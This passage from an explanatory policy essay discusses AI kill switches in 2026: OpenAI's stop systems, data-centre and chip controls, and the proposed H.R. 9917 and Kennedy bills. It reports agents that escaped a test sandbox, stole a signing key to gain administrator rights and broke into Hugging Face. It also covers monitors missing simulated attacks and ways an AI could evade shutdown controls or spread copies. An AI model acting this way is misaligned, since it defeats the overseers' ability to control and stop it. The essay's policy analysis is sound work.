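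In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company is working on software that would end a test if the staff on call didn't respond, and it eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the company had also told House Democrats about the automated shutdown work.

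The changes did not immediately make it quick to stop an agent. In September an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). That was less than half the delay on 19 July, but still long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

OpenAI has also built Control Room, a central stop system for its research computers. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Output also stops if Control Room goes down, so an AI could not escape by crashing it. A fault in the system would therefore stop research too. OpenAI can tolerate that in its laboratories, but the same design in ChatGPT could cut off all its users whenever the stop system failed.

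The 35 seconds start only after somebody has decided to shut the system down. If staff get the notification after 30 minutes and use their full half hour to investigate, the stop comes about an hour after the detection, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of that time. An hour would have been quick enough on 19 July to prevent the theft from the password store, which happened more than two and a half hours after the alert. To make shutdown much faster, OpenAI would have to shorten or skip the human investigation, which would lead to more false alarms.

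Stopping an AI also depends on monitors detecting that something is wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from that incident to improve how well they detect this kind of behaviour, so the estimate probably makes them look better than they are. Axios reports less encouraging results at Anthropic, whose monitors missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

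### Cutting off the building

If the developer can't or won't stop the model, the operator of the data centre can cut the power or the network connection. The operator is often a cloud company that rents chips to the developer, so it may have a different view of the risk. Barnett and colleagues sort possible controls by technical readiness, and they put monitoring and restricting AI at the data centre in the highest category, for controls that face no technical hurdles.

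Unplugging the network keeps the AI from reaching anything outside and leaves the machines on for investigators to examine. The AI can keep computing, though, and may damage whatever is inside. Cutting the power stops the computing but erases anything held only in working memory. Investigators who don't yet know what the AI has done would probably want the network cut first, with somebody ready to cut the power.

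A false alarm does more harm at a data centre than in the developer's own software, because one building may house many customers. A bank with records in the same building would go offline too. Restarting also takes care, as Facebook found in 2021.

Shutting down one data centre may not stop an AI, because large online services run in several so that they can survive the loss of one. If one stops responding, software sends its requests to another, just as BGP finds another path around a broken cable. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." The remedy is to order the company to stop the AI everywhere, the approach the Egyptian government took with its carriers. But that only works if the AI is running on one company's machines with the company's knowledge.

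Otherwise somebody has to find the AI. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI through its internet addresses. They think this could work well if the AI has spread to a few data centres. If many copies are on home computers or a botnet, finding them might be "effectively impossible". They also suggest slowing the spread by making cloud companies, banks and online job sites check that their customers are real people.

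### Chips that need permission to run

A control inside the chip would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described one to Hall: "Every minute, some message must come in." If the message from the authorities doesn't arrive, the chip stops. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license", according to Axios.

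This is safer than a chip that waits for an order to stop, since an AI could block the order by cutting its own connection. With a keep-alive design, cutting the connection stops the chip. A secure version would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a timer and a public key into each chip. The public key lets the chip check the authority's signature but can't be used to forge one.
2. The authority regularly signs a permission with a private key that it keeps secret. Each permission contains a new number or date, so nobody can record an old one and replay it.
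3. The chip checks the signature and the number. If both are valid, it resets the timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the chip refuses to compute until a new permission arrives.

Choosing how long each permission should last is hard. Suppose it lasts 24 hours and the chip gets a new one every hour. If the authority stops sending permissions, the chip will run for another 23 to 24 hours. That gives engineers time to repair the authority's computers if they fail by accident, but it also gives a rogue AI the same time to keep running. A permission that lasted one minute would stop the AI within a minute, but any fault longer than that would also stop the chip. An outage like Facebook's in 2021, which lasted more than five hours, would then shut down every chip that depended on the authority.

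So a timer alone can't provide both a fast stop and a tolerance for faults. The designers could add a direct stop order for speed and keep the expiry as a backup, or give chips in hospitals longer permissions than chips in research laboratories. But like Iran's white SIM cards, every exception would leave a gap in the shutdown, and an AI could keep running there.

The private key would also be a very valuable target. Anyone who stole it could keep a rogue AI running, and anyone who stopped the authority from sending permissions could shut down everybody else's AI. Critics made the same objection to a purpose-built internet switch, and it is harder to dismiss after the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from one of the company's internal servers and used it to give themselves administrator rights.

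None of this technology is ready. The think tank says that versions of it exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues give such hardware controls their lowest rating, which is for ideas that lack working prototypes. Both assessments can be right if the existing features work on honest customers but can't withstand a determined attacker, such as a rogue AI.

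Chips already in use would also have to be replaced or left without the control. If computing power grew tenfold in two years and every new chip had the control from the start, the old chips would make up only a tenth of the total at the end. But that tenth would equal all the computing power the world had when the programme began, which is plenty to run the models of that time.

A last difficulty is deciding who would send the permissions. A foreign government has little reason to buy chips that officials in Washington can turn off. Axios reports that the think tank wanted the countries with access to these chips to agree to build in the same controls. Foreign governments might be more willing to accept an international body, but it would probably take longer to decide.

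### An off switch for the whole field

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that believes the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. In their research agenda, Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a group of countries.

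The switch would have several levels, from a short pause in some activities to a long global halt. Barnett and Scher suggest that a first version might cover only the United States. They don't have a detailed design yet, and they list creating one among the most important research questions. Other questions on their list are whether the President could lawfully halt AI development tomorrow, how many false alarms to accept for each real danger missed, and how far powerful models could spread before an off switch became impossible.

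They want a halt, but their main argument is that even people who don't want one should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. This is a persuasive case for being able to shut down a data centre, which costs little to maintain and also helps against ordinary criminals. It is less persuasive for the full system, because keeping that option open would itself require a great deal of control. The technical paper's list of possible measures includes inspecting data centres, restricting sales of powerful home computers and tracking the location of important researchers.

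The institute's researchers acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority, but argue that supervising a few large projects now would be less intrusive than hunting for dangerous models later. They also worry that someone might seize the switch to gain power, and think a treaty with the same duties for every country would reduce that risk. The argument for early supervision is a good one if dangerous models are coming, but someone who doubts that has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

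The technical paper includes an emergency plan called Last-minute Wake-up, in which governments do little until an AI has caused serious harm, then shut it down and start monitoring the world's AI chips. The plan seems realistic about how governments behave, but it depends on tools that somebody would have to build before the emergency. Most of the paper's plans rely on some tools that are still at the lowest level of readiness.

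### Open weights and foreign data centres

None of this gives much control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can stop offering the download, but it can't delete the copies people already have or refuse requests to them, because those requests don't go through its servers. Barnett and colleagues warn that such proliferation "could make control of models impossible". A data centre can still switch off the copies it hosts, and a chip that needs permission could stop any model that ran on it, but none of the three controls would stop a copy running on a few ordinary machines in somebody's office.

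Open models also helped to contain the July incident. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. A rule that made every model easy to switch off would have left Hugging Face without this option.

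The US can order an American company to turn off its servers abroad, but it can't compel a Chinese company to turn off servers in China. Vermeer told Hall that doing any of this globally would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents so far, and the July incident supports him, because the agents depended throughout on models running on OpenAI's computers. Local measures might not be enough to stop an AI that had copied its own weights abroad.

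### Reasons not to press the button

The more people depend on AI, the more harm a shutdown does. When Anthropic's customers lost a tool in June, many could go back to older models. If hospitals, power companies and banks ran essential work on a single developer's models, stopping those models could cause the kind of harm the shutdown was meant to prevent. A service could reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure, but it would have to pay for that even in years when nothing went wrong.

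Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives also work against using a kill switch, even where building one would be trivial. A company that shuts down its model loses business immediately, and its competitors may gain it. If the danger was real, the shutdown mostly benefits other people, and there may never be visible evidence that it prevented a disaster.

OpenAI's record partly supports this. After the break-in, it accepted a large cost by pausing training on its newest models and moving staff to security work, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. But by then the incident was public, and continuing as usual would have been expensive too. Commercial pressure is also a poor explanation for the advice on 27 June, since stopping one internal test would have cost OpenAI very little. The staff on call seem to have underestimated how serious the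 incident was.

Nitzberg made a related point to Hall, that people have to decide when to use a kill switch, possibly before they know all the facts. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies should decide in advance how to respond, so that nobody has to invent a policy during an emergency. He thinks of a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" for stopping or isolating a system, or letting it fail safely. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, considers the image of a single switch too simple and, like Kahana, wants better monitoring.

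Kahana's advice fits the July incident best. A rule requiring developers to stop any agent found on the internet without permission would have applied in late May, before anybody understood the message board. It would also have stopped some harmless tests, but that is a minor disruption inside a laboratory. The rule would disrupt customers much more, and a company that adopted it alone might lose them. Making it compulsory for every developer would remove that disadvantage. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress that summer, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, but OpenAI already had that ability in July.

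## Government power to shut down AI: the bills of 2026 and the British refusal

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

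The government had already forced a shutdown that summer without such a law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the order showed the government had an enormous power but no coherent rules about when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The bill's sponsors complained in Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" instead. Lieberman had similarly defended his 2010 bill as a more careful substitute for Section 706.

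### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the version Lieu posted, covers a company only if it offers its AI technology to others, for example as a hosted service, and meets two size tests. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

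The definition includes companies that operate "a system that incorporates such technology", so a software company that builds somebody else's model into its own product could be covered too.

If "such technology" means a particular model, the revenue test would delay coverage of new models. A model launched in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the law would not apply to it until January 2028, however much it earned in between. By then its developer might have replaced it. The reach of the $100 million test could also change with the price of computing. If an hour on one chip costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price halves, it buys 100 million, and a model that took 60 million hours to train may no longer be covered, even though it is no safer.

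The Secretary could fix both problems, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. But the Secretary would then largely decide who is covered.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener with a similar cost threshold. It would have barred developers from training a model costing over $100 million unless they could carry out a "full shutdown." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. His objection applies more strongly to H.R. 9917, because its revenue test also leaves out a large, dangerous model with few paying customers.

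Rep. Ted Lieu said in an article republished by his office that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because once a company releases the weights "people just take them" and change them as they like. He did not rule out including such models in an alert system later. The bill's wording might still cover a large company that sold access to an open-weight model on its own servers.

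### What the companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference,
- end users' access,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use,
- shut down the technology altogether.

The drafters did not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference. Shutting down might also include halting training or turning off copies that only the company's staff use.

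The power to suspend accounts extends well beyond rogue AI. Companies would have to be able to cut off users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The clause requires companies only to have this ability, and an order to use it would still require an incident.

The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses. A company might slow the model down, disable one capability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure as well. Lieu's press release said the bill establishes this graduated framework, but the posted text only requires the Secretary to consider it.

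The bill's deadlines seem to be in the wrong order. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI, but the binding rules would be due three months earlier. It would make more sense to work out what a good shutdown looks like before requiring one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains to policymakers that emergency shutdown systems are common and standardised in refineries and chemical plants.

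A more serious omission is that the bill does not require companies to look for incidents. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report. Slow detection was OpenAI's main problem in the July incident.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident", which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Any of four things would count:

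- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

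Only the second has a threshold for harm. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), Reuters described a loss-of-control scenario as a "risky action", but the definition does not require any risk. It includes examples, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but is not limited to them. A coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. It would arguably have pursued a goal that nobody intended, so the company might have to tell Homeland Security.

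No sensible Secretary would shut down a model over that, and the bill requires orders to be proportionate. The broad definition also lets officials step in before an AI hurts anyone. The Secretary can act only once an incident "has occurred", and an AI caught evading its monitors already counts as one. If every incident required ten deaths, the Secretary would have to wait for a disaster. But the broad definition also lets a hostile Secretary find an incident at almost any company. The drafters could have used it only for reports and set a higher bar for shutdown orders.

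### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement or a judge's approval. Congress would get a report, but there would be no deadline for it.

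If the Secretary orders a company to shut down its main model, the company must preserve the weights and technical records, warn its users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Inspectors then check that it has complied. Preserving the weights is a good rule because it makes the shutdown reversible and keeps the evidence.

The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Customers have no such right under the bill, even if the order takes down software that a hospital relies on.

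The posted text sets no end date for an order, no renewal procedure, and no test for when a company may restart. If a company at first agrees that its model is dangerous and spends 90 days fixing it, both deadlines for a challenge will have passed. Under the bill, the company could then bring the model back only if the Secretary changed course. It would be easy to add an expiry date or a right to apply for a restart.

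A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day. Both far exceed the $5,000 maximum in Section 706, but $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would probably be a more effective threat.

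The bill provides no way to shut down an AI if the company still refuses or has lost control of its own machines. It does not give officials power over the electricity supply, or over a data centre whose owner only rents out the chips. President Trump has hinted at a technology for stopping dangerous AI, saying that we "always have something to stop them", Axios reported. But Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power quickly. They thought that if companies did not act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts. They also criticised current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to do it, a criticism that fits H.R. 9917.

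### The bill and its own two examples

Lieu's office said the bill addressed the problems behind both the June order and OpenAI's July incident, in which agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The emergency power probably would not have covered either.

OpenAI said the July incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A company lawyer would argue that everything the agents did was therefore part of structured testing and exempt. The government could answer that nobody was testing Hugging Face. The bill also defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the lawyer would have a reasonable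 case.

An unreleased model could qualify as covered technology, because the definition in the posted text mentions only the cost of computing. Broadband Breakfast raises a second doubt, that covered systems are those offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the model. This is less of an obstacle because the third-party condition is in the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI could meet it through the products it already sells.

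The bill fits the incident poorly because its sponsors had evidently written most of it before they could have known about the incident. The posted draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The sponsors later used the incident to argue for the bill.

The testing exemption makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and companies would have a reason to test less if every failed test risked a shutdown order. But the first signs of trouble are likely to appear in tests. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. If that had counted as an incident, a report would have been due by mid-June, almost a month before the main attack on Hugging Face. An exemption that ended when an AI reached a system outside the test would protect honest testing and still catch a case like this.

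The bill's terms fit the June order even less well. Officials were worried that Anthropic's models could help hackers. A model can help a hacker on request without disobeying anyone or hiding anything, and the bill's list of incidents doesn't include dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would probably still have had to use export controls.

### Compared with the 2010 bill

Lieberman's S. 3480, in its June 2010 committee version, dealt with a different danger, but a comparison shows which safeguards the new drafters kept.

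| | S. 3480 (2010) | H.R. 9917 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An ongoing or imminent attempt to exploit a cyber risk, seriously threatening listed systems | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | The President declares the emergency; the director of a new cybersecurity center chooses the measures | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
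| Target | Owners of systems whose disruption would cause a catastrophe | Companies that meet both size tests |
| Permitted action | Prepared response plans and the least disruptive measures that would work | Anything proportionate, including a full shutdown |
| Time limit | 30 days, renewable up to 120, then only with Congress's approval | None |
| Appeal | Within the department, against being listed; no court review | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
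| Penalty | A civil penalty of unspecified size | Up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The 2026 bill is better than the 2010 bill on judicial review, which CDT and Free Press had requested without success in 2010, and it is far clearer about penalties. It is worse on duration, because an order would stay in force until someone ended it.

H.R. 9917 also lacks the legal protection that S. 3480 offered to companies that obeyed. The posted text does not protect them from customers' lawsuits or compensate anybody for losses. Companies would therefore have more reason than under S. 3480 to fight a bad order, but also to delay obeying a good one.

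H.R. 9917 is easier to defend than the 2010 proposal because of what it would shut down. The order feared in 2010 would have cut off ordinary people who had nothing to do with the attack. An order under H.R. 9917 would stop the AI system that caused the trouble, and everyone would keep their internet connection. This advantage is smaller the more essential services depend on a few models.

### Critics and supporters

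Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question quite precisely but leaves the other two much more open, because its drafters did not define a shutdown and included unintended goals of every size.

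The Next Web pointed out that the bill would give the shutdown power to a Homeland Security department under President Trump, whose administration had barred Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left". A government that can shut down AI companies can also threaten them, and a company might try to avoid a shutdown order by giving way on something unrelated to safety. Court review offers some protection, but the company would lose its business while it waited for a ruling.

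Supporters reasonably reply that the government is already doing this with fewer rules. Under the bill, Homeland Security would at least have to identify an incident, keep its response proportionate, report to Congress and defend itself in court. But the bill only adds a section to the Homeland Security Act and leaves export controls unchanged, so an official who found the new conditions inconvenient could go back to using those controls. The 2010 bill left the same gap by not restricting Section 706.

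Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen made a different argument against the idea in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They describe a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is working on the electricity grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They call this good science fiction and bad policy. The scenario does expose a weakness in the bill, because once the company is locked out, ordering it to shut down the AI achieves nothing, and somebody has to go to the building and cut the power. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to prepare, because a proper shutdown capability would have to work without those passwords.

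Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI much smarter than people would find ways around attempts to control it, and might manipulate us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. If he is right, any switch is most vulnerable through the people who control it. H.R. 9917 needs several officials and a company's engineers to act before anything stops, so a persuasive AI would have to win over only some of them. Chips that need regular permission to run would make this harder for the AI. Hinton's warning is not a reason to do without a switch for today's systems, since engineers were able to stop OpenAI's agents.

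Supporters also argue that the bill would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expected developers with good controls to win customers. That is plausible if the company holds the switch, but less so if the government does, because a business choosing a supplier after the June suspension might prefer a model that officials could not turn off. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a great step but wanted more done about the risk of human extinction.

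Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office describes the question as being about whether companies should be able to shut down their models, so the result does not show that 86% want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to do so.

### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the companies rather than the government would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, who had sponsored the 2020 bill to repeal the President's shutdown powers, objected.

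Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

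Paul's example is a good argument for a size test like the one in H.R. 9917, which would spare most medical software. But such a test wouldn't protect a prescription checker that runs on a frontier model and stops when the model does. Paul's objection to the procedure was stronger. The next day he called it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Unanimous consent would have let the Senate pass a requirement that could affect much of the economy without a debate or a recorded vote.

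Kennedy's approach avoids giving a hostile administration a power it could abuse. But it leaves the decision to companies, whose incentives work against using a switch, as Vermeer pointed out. OpenAI already had a switch in July, so Kennedy's bill would have changed little about that incident unless it also made the company watch its agents more closely.

One senator objected to the bill and nobody voted on it, so headlines that the Senate had blocked it made the opposition sound more formal than it was. Still, Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything. The day before his attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Kennedy's bill beside Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None of the three had a timetable for a vote.

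### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in the same week, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The main argument was that a country that held back would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

The argument that a British switch would not help is a good one against a long national halt. Britain can't switch off servers in Virginia, and if it stopped its own developers while American ones carried on, it would give up the benefits of their work and still face the danger.

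It is much less convincing against an emergency switch. Suppose a rogue AI is running in a data centre outside London. Cutting it off would protect people in Britain whatever American companies were building. Britain would lose its AI services for perhaps a few days, but it would not have to give up developing AI. If the AI also had copies in America, British officials would need American officials to act too, but they would still want to cut off the copy they could reach.

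Britain depends on American AI, and British customers also lost access to Anthropic's best models when officials in Washington forced the June suspension. They were therefore already subject to a kill switch that their own government did not control. A British switch would not have kept those models running. Backup suppliers, or an agreement with the United States on notice before a shutdown, might have helped.

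### Where the bills stand

In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. He called it "a common sense idea" that could become law in that time, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. In January he will help set the agenda of a Democratic majority.

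The kill switch is also competing for attention with a larger dispute over whether federal AI rules should replace state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan oversight bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Testing and auditing rules might do more than H.R. 9917 to address the weakness that OpenAI's incident exposed, since a company has to notice a problem before anyone can order it to stop.

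If Congress does not pass H.R. 9917 by early January, the bill will lapse, as S. 3480 did. Lieu could reintroduce it with far more influence in the House, but he would still have to get it through the Senate, where Kennedy could not advance a milder bill.
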